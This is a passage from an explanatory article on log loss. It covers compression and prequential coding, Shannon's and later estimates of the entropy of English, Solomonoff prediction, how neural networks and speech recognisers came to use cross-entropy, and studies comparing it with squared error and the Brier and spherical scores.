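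For any amount of data, there is a model size beyond which further parameters add more to the compressed file than they save. One gigabyte is very little data for a model of Chinchilla's size. A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens is roughly 40 terabytes, and 140 gigabytes of parameters would add about 0.35 percentage points to its compressed size as a share of the original.

### Sending the text without the weights

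There is a better way to account for the model, because the sender doesn't have to transmit the weights at all. In sequential or "prequential" coding, both sides start with the same untrained network, the same training program and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first piece of data with the untrained network. The receiver decodes it, and both sides train their networks on it in exactly the same way. They use the updated networks for the second piece, and so on. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, identical updates keep the two copies identical throughout. If θ_i stands for the parameters after i pieces, the length of the file is

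−log₂ q_{θ_0}(x_1) − log₂ q_{θ_1}(x_2) − … − log₂ q_{θ_{n−1}}(x_n),

plus the small training program. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained model.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) tested this on image labels. The receiver has MNIST's 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits and needs the digit each one shows. Giving all ten digits equal probability takes 199 kilobits. Sending a network's weights at 32 bits each takes more than 8,600 kilobits before any labels are sent. Sequential coding took 4.1 kilobits, about 0.07 bits per label. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of 50,000 photographs, it took 45.3 kilobits, compared with 166 for equal probabilities. So a network with far more parameters than there are labels can still compress the labels.

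The same method distinguishes learning from memorising. A large network can fit randomly assigned labels with a training loss near zero. But Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that any coding method has less than a one in a thousand chance of shortening such labels by more than 11 bits. Under sequential coding the network has to predict each label before training on it, so memorising does not help.

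Language models process most of their training text only once, and the training program records the loss on each batch before updating the parameters. The sum of these losses, the area under the training curve, is therefore the size of the file that sequential coding would produce. If a training run covers a trillion tokens and the loss averages 3.0 bits per token but falls to 2.6 by the end, the file would take 375 gigabytes. If the recipient already had the final model, the same text would take 325 gigabytes. Blier and Ollivier interpret this 50-gigabyte difference as the information about the data that the weights contain.

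In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this area above the final loss as a rough measure of what a model has learned, but warn that the subtraction is not rigorous. Their stricter method, which encodes a model trained on another model's output, usually gives a figure several times smaller.

Sequential coding removes the need to count a model's parameters when compressing the text it trains on. This doesn't extend to Chinchilla's results on images and speech, because a receiver who starts with an untrained network would first need all of Chinchilla's training text. The file's length also depends on the model's loss throughout training, so if two models reach the same final loss, the one that learned more slowly produces the longer file.

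### How many bits English takes

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used the link between prediction and coding to estimate the entropy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take 4.70 bits to encode. Using their actual frequencies lowers this to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer sequences, so he relied on people's knowledge of their language.

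In Shannon's experiment, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, learning the right answer after each guess. One subject got 89 of 129 characters right and made most mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon then replaced each correct guess with a dash. He argued that the whole passage could be recovered from this reduced record, because an identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could fill in the dashes. The twin has the same role as the receiver's copy of a language model.

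In another version the subject kept guessing until right, and Shannon counted the guesses. With the 100 preceding characters known, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. If q_i is the share of characters that take i guesses, an ideal guesser's results put the entropy between

Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i and −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

This gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Shannon warned that the samples were small and that he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though he thought it held for his human subjects too.

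The range is wide because the order of someone's guesses doesn't show how confident they were. In *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had subjects bet on the next character, at odds that paid 27 times the winning stake. If a gambler starts with one dollar and always divides all the money according to the probabilities q, the capital after n characters is 27ⁿ times the probability of the text under q. The average log loss is therefore log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, minus the average number of doublings per character. According to Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, individual subjects scored 1.3 to 1.7 bits and their combined bets scored 1.3. Mahoney thinks these figures are too high because people overrate unlikely events, and argues for 1.1 bits or less, extrapolating from a simple program that used only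 five characters of context.

Language models output probabilities directly, so researchers can use them to estimate entropy without collecting guesses or bets. The results are upper bounds on the entropy, as are Zhong and colleagues' figures of 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues found that their models' code lengths fell within Shannon's range with 100 characters of context, even though their alphabet had 93 characters and his had 27. As the context grew, the models could predict a larger share of tokens with near certainty.

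The bound holds only for text the model has not memorised. Chinchilla's 8.3% on Wikipedia comes to 0.66 bits per byte, but its training data included Wikipedia and the file contains a lot of repetitive markup, so this is not a reliable estimate for English.

### Does better compression mean better understanding?

The idea that compression is central to intelligence comes mainly from Ray Solomonoff, who published a general theory of prediction in 1964, and Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. The argument is that any regularity in a text can make it more predictable and therefore easier to compress. People's writing reflects grammar, arithmetic, physics and human motives, so a program that compressed it as far as possible would have to use all of them.

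The equivalence of prediction and compression is a theorem, and so is Solomonoff's main result. Solomonoff's predictor averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program q of ℓ(q) bits a weight of 2^−ℓ(q). The probability S(x) that it gives to a text is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

S(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x), and therefore −log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

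On any text, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a given program by at most the program's length. If the program is a million bits long and the text has a trillion tokens, the excess is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

No computer can run this predictor. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why, using an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing the digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor has a loss of at least 1 bit on every digit, so it does no better than a coin toss. But the sequence follows a definite rule, so a program that contained the rule would have no loss. Every real predictor, including every language model, therefore fails on some sequences that another program predicts perfectly.

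Solomonoff's supporters accept this and treat the predictor as a standard to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that it cannot be computed and that other methods may do better on short sequences. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. The choice of language matters less in the long run because the predictions are guaranteed to converge, but Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations lose this guarantee. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation under a suitable choice of language, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method. These objections seem decisive against using the theorem as evidence about neural networks. The theorem does not show which regularities a network of limited size will learn from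 a limited amount of text.

The ideal predictor also has unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a cellular automaton after 48 steps. A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. The loss quickly fell to its minimum under rule 15, kept falling slowly under rule 54, and didn't fall at all under rule 30. All three rules are equally short, and a predictor with enough time could apply any of them. The models learned little under rule 15, where their loss was lowest, and much more under rule 54.

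The order of the data also matters. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position of a chess game before the moves instead of after them, the loss was higher, but by their measure the models learned more structure.

Compression correlates with benchmark scores among existing models, but this is an empirical finding, and no theorem connects the number of bits saved with understanding. Log loss counts every bit equally, whether it comes from spelling, style, formatting or reasoning. Suppose the 1,000-token text with a loss of 1,107 bits is the solution to a mathematics problem, and the last token is the answer. A model that raises its probability for the right answer from 50% to 99% saves 0.99 bits, less than 0.1% of the total. It could save as much on a single word by learning that the author writes "colour" and not "color".

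Models learn spelling and style early, so a model that keeps improving must plausibly find its later savings in harder regularities. These savings may be very small relative to the total code length. Finzi and colleagues estimate that typical datasets contain orders of magnitude more unpredictable information than learnable structure. Passwords, file identifiers and arbitrary choices between synonyms all take up bits that a model could not save by understanding the text better.

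## How neural networks and language models came to be trained on log loss

The arguments for log loss from likelihood, forecasting and coding were all in print by the 1970s, but the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s trained them to minimise squared error. They moved to log loss gradually, at first mainly because networks learned faster with it. Meanwhile, speech recognition engineers were fitting language models by maximum likelihood without neural networks. Current language models combine the two traditions.

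### Squared error and its flat regions

A typical network of the 1980s ended in a row of output units. Each unit added up its weighted inputs to get a number z, and the logistic function squeezed z into the range from 0 to 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The training program compared y with a target t, usually 0 or 1, and used backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. Backpropagation applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. It works with any differentiable loss, but most people used the squared error, (y − t)². Squared error was still the most common choice when Richard and Lippmann reviewed the field in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (1991). It performed well on large practical problems, suited networks that predict quantities as well as those that choose between categories, and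 let a program calculate the best weights directly for the simplest networks.

Squared error combines badly with the logistic function, however. Its derivative with respect to z is

2(y − t) · y(1 − y).

The factor y(1 − y) is the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 at y = 0.5 and close to zero at both ends. If the target is 1 and the unit outputs 0.01, the derivative has a magnitude of only about 0.02, although the output is almost as wrong as it can be. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) gives the example of a unit whose target is 1 and whose output rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. The squared error hardly changes, while the log loss falls by 3.3 bits.

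Learning also slows down when an output is nearly right. At a conference in 1987, two physicists proposed replacing squared error with log likelihood for this reason, among others. Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, used the example of medical diagnosis, where the inputs are symptoms and each output is the probability of one illness. If the outputs are probabilities, the natural choice is the set of weights that makes the diagnoses in the database most likely. For a single output, that means minimising

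−t ln y − (1 − t) ln(1 − y).

Suppose the target is 0 and the output is a small number ε. The derivative of squared error with respect to the output is 2ε, so the network learns very little from the example. The derivative of log loss is 1/(1 − ε), or about 1. Researchers had worked around the problem by changing the targets from 1 and 0 to values such as 0.8 and 0.2, which the outputs could reach. This helped training finish, but a network that fitted these targets perfectly would output 0.8 for an illness that was certainly present.

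Baum and Wilczek took the derivative at the output. To find out how far z moves, one still has to multiply by the slope of the logistic curve. With a target of 1, the log loss is −ln y, its derivative with respect to y is −1/y, and multiplying by y(1 − y) gives y − 1. With a target of 0, the same calculation gives y. In both cases the result is

y − t,

the output minus the target. The flat factor has cancelled. When the output is 0.01 and the target is 1, the derivative is 0.99 in size, about 50 times as large as under squared error. When the output is 0.01 and the target is 0, it is 0.01, compared with 0.0002 for squared error. Learning does slow down near the right answer under log loss, but much less.

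To illustrate the difference, suppose the target is 1 and a program adjusts a single z directly, moving it at each step by the size of the derivative.

| Change in the output | Steps with log loss | Steps with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.5 | 10 | about 5,000 |
| From 0.01 to 0.5 | 6 | about 60 |
| From 0.5 to 0.99 | about 100 | about 2,600 |

Larger steps would speed up all three squared-error cases by roughly the same factor, but the gap between the columns ranges from 10-fold to 500-fold.

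Hinton notes that the Boltzmann machine, a type of network he and two colleagues described in 1985, already minimised a KL divergence and therefore log loss. He had also discussed the loss in a 1987 technical report.

### Faster learning, similar accuracy

Baum and Wilczek thought log likelihood would "very likely" make learning more efficient, but they reported no experiments. Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988) tested the idea on an artificial problem in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*. They trained networks to classify strings of ten binary digits by whether the ones formed two blocks, as in 0110011100, or three, using 100 of the 792 possible strings. Each hidden unit received between two and six neighbouring digits, depending on the version of the network. The table gives averages over the runs that learned the whole training set.

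| Digits per hidden unit | Passes through the data, squared error | Passes, log loss | New patterns right, squared error | New patterns right, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 339 | 84 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1,995 | 593 | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 2,077 | 269 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 2,161 | 225 | 73% | 74% |
| 6 | 2,147 | 189 | 68% | 68% |

Training with log loss was 3 to 11 times faster, even though Solla and colleagues had to halve the step size to stop the weights from oscillating. The networks were no better on new patterns, and in two of the five versions they were somewhat worse. Solla and colleagues argued that a better loss helps the program find weights that fit the training data, but that many sets of weights do so and they differ widely in how well they generalise. They left open whether log loss was preferable in general.

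Other evidence from the period was similar. Richard and Lippmann cite experiments in which cross-entropy shortened training on artificial problems, but the two losses gave similar error rates in a large phoneme classification experiment and in a comparison on vowels. Similar error rates are to be expected if both losses lead a sufficiently flexible network to the true probabilities, as Miller and colleagues also proved. But cross-entropy gave better results on an artificial diagnosis problem by John Hopfield, where the targets were known probabilities instead of zeros and ones. Around 1990, then, researchers had no strong reason to switch to cross-entropy for more accurate classification, and shorter training was the stronger reason.

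### Softmax and its gradient

Logistic outputs suit a patient who may have several illnesses at once. They do not suit a choice of one word from a list, because each output lies between 0 and 1 but nothing makes them add up to 1. The solution came from a British speech researcher, John Bridle. In a paper for a 1989 conference, Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, recommended exponentiating the raw outputs and dividing by the total:

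q_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}.

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. The largest z gets the largest probability. Bridle described the formula as a smooth version of picking the maximum and so named it "softmax". The z values are now usually called logits. With two outcomes, softmax gives the same probabilities as the logistic function applied to the difference between the two logits.

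Bridle also replaced squared error with the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. He justified this by imagining that the network chooses a class at random according to its output probabilities. Minimising the total log loss then maximises the probability that the network gets every training example right.

To find the gradient, let c be the outcome that occurred. The logarithm turns the softmax fraction into a difference, so

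L = −ln q_c = −z_c + ln Σ_j e^{z_j}.

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_i is e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}, which is q_i. The first term contributes −1 if i is the outcome that occurred and 0 otherwise. Therefore

∂L/∂z_i = q_i − 1 if i = c, and q_i otherwise,

which is again the predicted probability minus the target. Bridle concluded that softmax and the log score are "natural partners".

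In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model predicts the token after "So long and thanks for". The gradient depends on which token comes next.

| Token | Predicted probability | Derivative if "all" comes next | Derivative if "that" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.92 |

The training program moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. If "all" comes next, its logit goes up and the other three go down, with the logit of the most probable wrong token falling the most. The four derivatives add up to zero, and backpropagation uses them to compute the derivatives for the rest of the network.

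None of these derivatives can exceed 1 in size, although the loss has no upper limit. A garbled token to which the model assigned a probability of one in a trillion has a loss of about 40 bits, but the derivative at its logit is about −1, only twice the size of the derivative for a token with a probability of one half. Errors in the training text therefore affect each step less than their share of the average loss would suggest.

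When the same context occurs many times, the derivatives average to q_i − p_i, where p_i is the share of those cases in which token i came next. The average is zero when the predicted probabilities match these shares.

### Convexity, and the push towards certainty

Log loss is a convex function of the logits, so its graph never curves downwards. If the logits move along a straight line, each at its own constant rate, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of those rates under the model's probabilities, which can't be negative. Squared error on the output of a logistic function is not convex in the logit. With a target of 1, its graph curves downwards wherever the output is below one third, and it flattens out as the output approaches zero.

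In a network without hidden layers, the logits are weighted sums of the inputs, so the loss is also convex in the weights, and gradient descent cannot get trapped in a local minimum worse than the best one. This guarantee does not extend to networks with hidden layers, where log loss only removes the flat region at the final step, though that can still help. Solla and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck in the version of their experiment with two digits per hidden unit. Over all runs, including the stuck ones, networks got 95% of the training patterns right under squared error and 100% under log loss. They thought this was partly because cancelling the logistic slope eliminates false minima where an output is stuck at 1 and should be 0, or the reverse.

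A drawback of the same gradient is that it keeps raising the model's confidence after every training answer is right. It reaches zero only if the model gives the correct outcome a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax with finite logits never does. With two outcomes, if the correct logit is ahead by m, the loss is ln(1 + e^−m). The network picks the right outcome whether m is 2, 4 or 8, but the loss falls from 0.127 nats to 0.018 to 0.0003. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles m. If some set of weights gets every training example right, larger multiples of it always have a lower loss, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. In practice, developers limit the growth by stopping training early or adding a penalty for large weights.

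When a context recurs with different next words, the pushes towards those words balance once the predictions match the words' frequencies. When a context occurs only once, nothing balances the push towards memorising the text. Many researchers at the time welcomed confident outputs, and a common rule of thumb held that outputs far from 0 and 1 meant the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann criticised this rule, pointing out that such outputs may be correct if the categories overlap.

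### Speech recognition and the origin of perplexity

IBM set up a speech recognition group in 1972. According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the company was worried that computers would become fast enough for everything customers wanted to do, and speech recognition seemed likely to need a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, was an information theorist, as was his colleague Lalit Bahl. They treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given an acoustic signal A, the recogniser looks for the string of words W that maximises

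P(A | W) · P(W).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce these sounds. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all, and it determines the choice between strings that sound alike. The group called the model that supplies this second probability a "language model", a term that Jelinek says originated at IBM. Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer (1983) presented the whole approach as maximum likelihood decoding in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*.

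This group also introduced perplexity. At first the IBM researchers used sentences from a small artificial grammar, whose probabilities they knew exactly. A competing project funded by ARPA, the US defence research agency, measured the difficulty of its task by the "branching factor", the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek calls this a false measure. IBM replaced it with perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. If half the points in a sentence allow 2 equally likely words and the other half allow 100, the average number of choices is 51, but the average entropy is 3.82 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 14. IBM's grammar had a perplexity of about 7, and the ARPA task only about 2.

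Around 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and now it had to estimate the probabilities. Stan Petrick, a linguist at IBM, offered to "just make a little grammar", but never did. The group instead used trigrams, which the computer designer John Cocke had suggested. In a trigram model, the probability of a word depends on the two words before it. The maximum likelihood estimate of that probability is the number of times the three words occurred in sequence in the training text, divided by the number of times the first two did. This gives a probability of zero to any trigram missing from the training text, so the recogniser was bound to make a mistake if a speaker said one.

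The group's remedy was to mix the trigram frequency with the frequencies for shorter contexts:

P(w_3 | w_1, w_2) = λ_3 f(w_3 | w_1, w_2) + λ_2 f(w_3 | w_2) + λ_1 f(w_3),

where the weights λ add up to 1. A program cannot choose the weights on the text that supplied the counts, because giving all the weight to the trigram frequencies would always fit that text best. So the researchers chose the weights that gave the highest likelihood on a separate, held-out piece of text. Log loss was thus already the objective at both stages, first for the frequencies and then for the weights, long before anyone used it to train a large neural language model.

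By the early 1990s the group had far more text. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) fitted a trigram model to 583 million words and measured its cross-entropy on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose from 1961. It achieved 1.75 bits per character, compared with 4.43 for a standard Unix compression program. They proposed cross-entropy on this corpus as a public test for all language models. The test scores characters instead of words, so competitors did not have to agree on a vocabulary. They admitted that, as linguistics, the trigram model "seems almost moronic", since it ignores meaning and most of grammar, and they expected models with better linguistic knowledge to beat it soon.

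Brown and colleagues also wrote that lower cross-entropy led directly to better speech recognition, translation and spelling correction. But by the end of the 1990s, researchers knew of many models that had much lower perplexity and did not improve speech recognition.

Bridle's paper shows that ideas were already passing between neural network and speech research by 1989. Speech researchers at the time usually fitted a separate model of the sounds of each word. A group at IBM had proposed adjusting the models together to make the correct word more probable given the sound, which they called maximum mutual information training. Bridle pointed out that, with the word frequencies held fixed, this method is the same as minimising the log loss of a softmax network. On a ten-class problem based on recordings of vowels, training a simple classifier this way raised its accuracy on new data from 68%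 to 78%. But these models classified sounds, and researchers still estimated the probabilities of word sequences by counting.

### Neural language models

Counting word sequences has two limitations that more text only partly solves. An n-gram model, which conditions on the previous n − 1 words, rarely has enough data to use more than a few words of context. It also treats all words as equally different. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" makes "A dog was running in a room" more probable only through word sequences that the two sentences share.

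Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, gave each word a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which the network learned during training. Words with similar uses tend to end up with similar numbers, so training on one sentence also raises the probability of many related sentences. The network takes the numbers for the preceding words, passes them through a hidden layer, and uses a softmax to give a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Training maximises the average log probability of the next word, minus a penalty on large weights. In the published algorithm, the gradient for each output is 1 if that word occurred and 0 if it did not, minus the word's predicted probability. This is Bridle's gradient with the sign reversed, because the algorithm is maximising.

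Using a sequence as its own source of targets was an older idea. Hinton, thinking of sound waves, had suggested in 1989 that a network could take one part of a sequence as input and the next item as the desired output, which would force it to find features that help prediction. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber had also trained networks to predict the next character for text compression. Bengio and colleagues added scale and a direct comparison with the best n-gram models on perplexity, the field's standard measure. Log loss made the comparison simple, because a network that minimises log loss is minimising the logarithm of perplexity.

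The neural network's best perplexity on the Brown Corpus was 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On Associated Press news it was 109, compared with 117. Both results came from averaging the network's probabilities with those of a trigram model, which always helped. Increasing the context from two words to four improved the network but not the n-gram models.

Later networks were recurrent, meaning they kept a running summary of the text instead of looking at a fixed number of words. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, reduced perplexity by around 50% with a mixture of several such networks. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) released a benchmark with almost a billion words of training text. A recurrent network was the best single type of model on it, and combining several techniques reduced perplexity by 35%.

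| Study | Best n-gram perplexity | Perplexity with neural models | Saving in bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, Brown Corpus | 312 | 252 | 0.31 |
| Bengio and colleagues, news | 117 | 109 | 0.10 |
| Mikolov and colleagues | not given here | around 50% lower | about 1.0 |
| Chelba and colleagues | 67.6 | 35% lower, or about 44 | 0.62 |

The percentages can be misleading because perplexity is the exponential of log loss. A perplexity of 67.6 corresponds to 6.08 bits per word, so a 35% reduction in perplexity is only a 10% reduction in log loss. Speech recognition also improved by less than perplexity did. Mikolov and colleagues' models made around 18% fewer word errors on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and around 5% fewer on a much harder test, where the n-gram model had more training text.

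### From a component to a general-purpose model

Until the late 2010s, language models were mostly used as parts of other systems, such as speech recognisers and translators. OpenAI's first GPT model, published in 2018, used language modelling as preparation for other tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer, a network that can draw on any earlier position in its context, to minimise next-token log loss on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained the model further on labelled examples for each task, using log loss on the correct label. The approach set records on 9 of 12 benchmarks in areas such as question answering and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

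In 2018, Radford and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which training objectives produced the most useful representations of text. Researchers had tried language modelling, translation and predicting how sentences fit together, and each was best on some tasks. Google's BERT, from the same year, learned to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. It also used log loss, so researchers disagreed much more about what to predict than about how to score the predictions. One advantage of next-token prediction was that the resulting model could also write text. OpenAI kept this objective for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, while greatly increasing the size of the network and the amount of training text.

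Nobody had proved that this was the best way to build a general-purpose system, but it was easy to scale up for several practical reasons. The first was that targets were plentiful. The largest labelled dataset that Radford and colleagues used had about 550,000 examples, each of which someone had to label. Each pretraining update used 64 passages of 512 tokens, or about 33,000 predictions, so 17 updates provided as many targets as the whole labelled dataset. During training, the network can make all the predictions in a passage at once, because the training program already has the true text and only needs to hide the later tokens from each position.

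The loss also takes little compute. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into next-token probabilities, so the program only has to normalise over the vocabulary. A Boltzmann machine minimises the same kind of loss, but defines probabilities over all joint states of its units. Hinton explains that it has to settle into equilibrium twice, once with the correct outputs fixed and once without, and then estimate its gradient from the difference between two noisy measurements. A next-token model gets the exact gradient for a batch of text from one forward and one backward pass, without having to generate text or have anyone judge its output.

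The softmax once took up much of the computation in neural language models. An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word without considering the others, but a softmax needs the logits of all of them. In one of Bengio and colleagues' networks, with a vocabulary of about 18,000 words, the output layer took up 99.7% of the computation. Five passes through 14 million words of news took about three weeks on 40 processors. The output layer's share has since fallen because the rest of the network has grown. Its computation grows in proportion to the network's width, while that of the other layers grows with the square of the width. By a rough count, the output layer accounted for about a quarter of the multiplications per token in the first GPT, and much less in larger models.

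In 1989 Hinton considered backpropagation in its existing form inadequate for larger tasks, because training time on an ordinary computer seemed to grow roughly with the cube of the number of weights. A network with more weights took longer to process each example, needed more examples, and had to go through them more times. Abundant unlabelled text mostly removes the need for this repetition, since a model can see new text throughout training. Parallel hardware makes the other two factors more manageable.

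Finally, log loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computation, so they can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large run before paying for it. Accuracy on a difficult test is less useful for this because it may stay near zero for small models.

### What current models minimise

Next-token log loss is still the main objective in pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook presents it as the standard method, and researchers compare the newest open base models, such as Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, by their log loss on the same text. The companies with the strongest models publish few details of how they train them, so the evidence for those models is less direct.

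The full training objective often contains terms besides the log loss on the next token. Most developers apply some form of weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and has much the same purpose as the penalty that Bengio and colleagues used. Many large models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, known as experts, and developers may add a small term to spread the tokens more evenly among them. Some developers also train the model to predict tokens beyond the next one, and score those predictions with log loss too.

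## What happened when other losses were tried

In the late 1980s, networks learned faster with log loss than with squared error but classified new examples no better. Researchers have since repeated the comparison with modern networks, and a few groups have changed only the loss in language models. They have found good substitutes for log loss in classification and in the later stages of training, but the case for replacing it in pretraining is much weaker.

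### Squared error in modern classifiers

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained existing networks for language, speech and images with log loss and with squared error. They kept nearly all the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for log loss and averaged the results over five random starting points. Squared error did at least as well as log loss on 17 of 20 tasks: 9 of the 10 language tasks, all 6 speech tasks and 2 of the 4 image tasks. Many of the differences were small.

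| Task and network | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases, fine-tuned BERT (accuracy) | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Recognising paraphrases, small recurrent network (accuracy) | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| Transcribing audiobooks (word errors) | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| Classifying photographs, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| Classifying photographs, EfficientNet (accuracy) | 77.0% | 74.6% |

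Squared error needed some adjustments. Hui and Belkin removed the softmax and trained the raw outputs directly towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, which avoids the flat regions that had slowed training with squared error in the 1980s. They also changed the learning rate on some tasks and had to rescale the loss on those with 42 or more classes. With 1,000 classes, they raised the target for the correct output from 1 to 30 and gave its error 15 times as much weight. Training on the audiobooks still took 30 passes through the data instead of 20.

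A later proposal combines the two losses so that nobody has to tune these extra numbers. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, keep the softmax and log loss for the correct class c, and add the average squared logit of the C − 1 wrong classes:

−ln q_c + (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠c} z_j².

Squentropy had the best or joint best result on 24 of 34 tasks. On 26 of 32 tasks it was also better calibrated than either alternative, meaning that its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Networks trained with log loss on many passes through a small dataset become overconfident, and squentropy's added term counters this by pulling their probabilities towards an even split. This improved calibration even though squentropy is not a proper score. With two classes and a true probability of 0.7, its expected loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.57.

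### Why text generation is different

Classification accuracy depends only on which class has the highest output, but generating text means sampling from the whole distribution, so the probabilities of the other tokens matter too. The language tasks in Hui and Belkin's study also had only two answers each, while a language model chooses among 50,000 or more tokens. Squared error already needed rescaling at 42 classes. BERT was pretrained with log loss, so its results are evidence only about fine-tuning.

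Of the tasks in these studies, next-character prediction is the closest to language modelling, and no loss was clearly best at it. On text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to letters and spaces, the model predicted 73.2% of characters correctly with squared error, 72.8% with log loss and 71.5% with squentropy. On enwik8, which keeps the punctuation and markup, the figures were 76.7%, 77.5% and 77.0% respectively.

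Hui and colleagues report a calibration error of 58% for squared error on text8, compared with 6% for log loss. Much of this gap arises because they converted outputs to probabilities with a softmax, although training with squared error had pushed those outputs towards 0 and 1. With 27 characters, an output of 1 for the right character and 0 for the rest gives the right character a probability of only 9.5%. A fairer test for language models would keep the softmax during training and change only the loss.

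### Three proper scores on the same texts

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared the log, Brier and spherical scores in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, applying each score to one token at a time. They trained Transformers from scratch on English–German translation, English–French translation and news summaries. All three scores are strictly proper, so they would lead to the same model with unlimited data and capacity, but models trained with the log score converged fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last.

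Shao and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is a confound, since they used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for log loss. The other is that log loss has a larger gradient early in training. A rough calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose an untrained network gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability. The derivative at the correct token's logit then has a size of about 1 for log loss, 1/179 for the spherical score and 1/16,000 for the Brier score, which matches the order of their results. Common optimisers rescale their steps, so a gradient that is small everywhere need not slow training much. But under the other two scores, a correct token with a low probability also has far less influence than one with a moderate probability, and early in training most correct tokens have low probabilities.

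The ranking changed when Shao and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint of each model trained on log loss and switched to another score for the remaining steps, keeping the total amount of training the same. On English–German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.6 to 28.0 with the Brier score and 28.1 with the spherical score.

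The gains were larger with Meta's LLaMA models, which Shao and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 example requests and responses. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Translation | 7B, log loss | 7B, Brier | 13B, log loss | 13B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.4 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| German to English | 17.9 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| English to Chinese | 13.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 17.1 |
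| Chinese to English | 13.2 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Average | 17.6 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 22.4 |

With the Brier score, the 7-billion-parameter model translated about as well as the 13-billion-parameter model did with log loss, but the average gain was only half as large for the bigger model. The spherical score gave similar results. On a test of open-ended conversation, the models fine-tuned with the Brier and spherical scores did better at reasoning and extracting information, while the log-loss model did better at writing and role-play.

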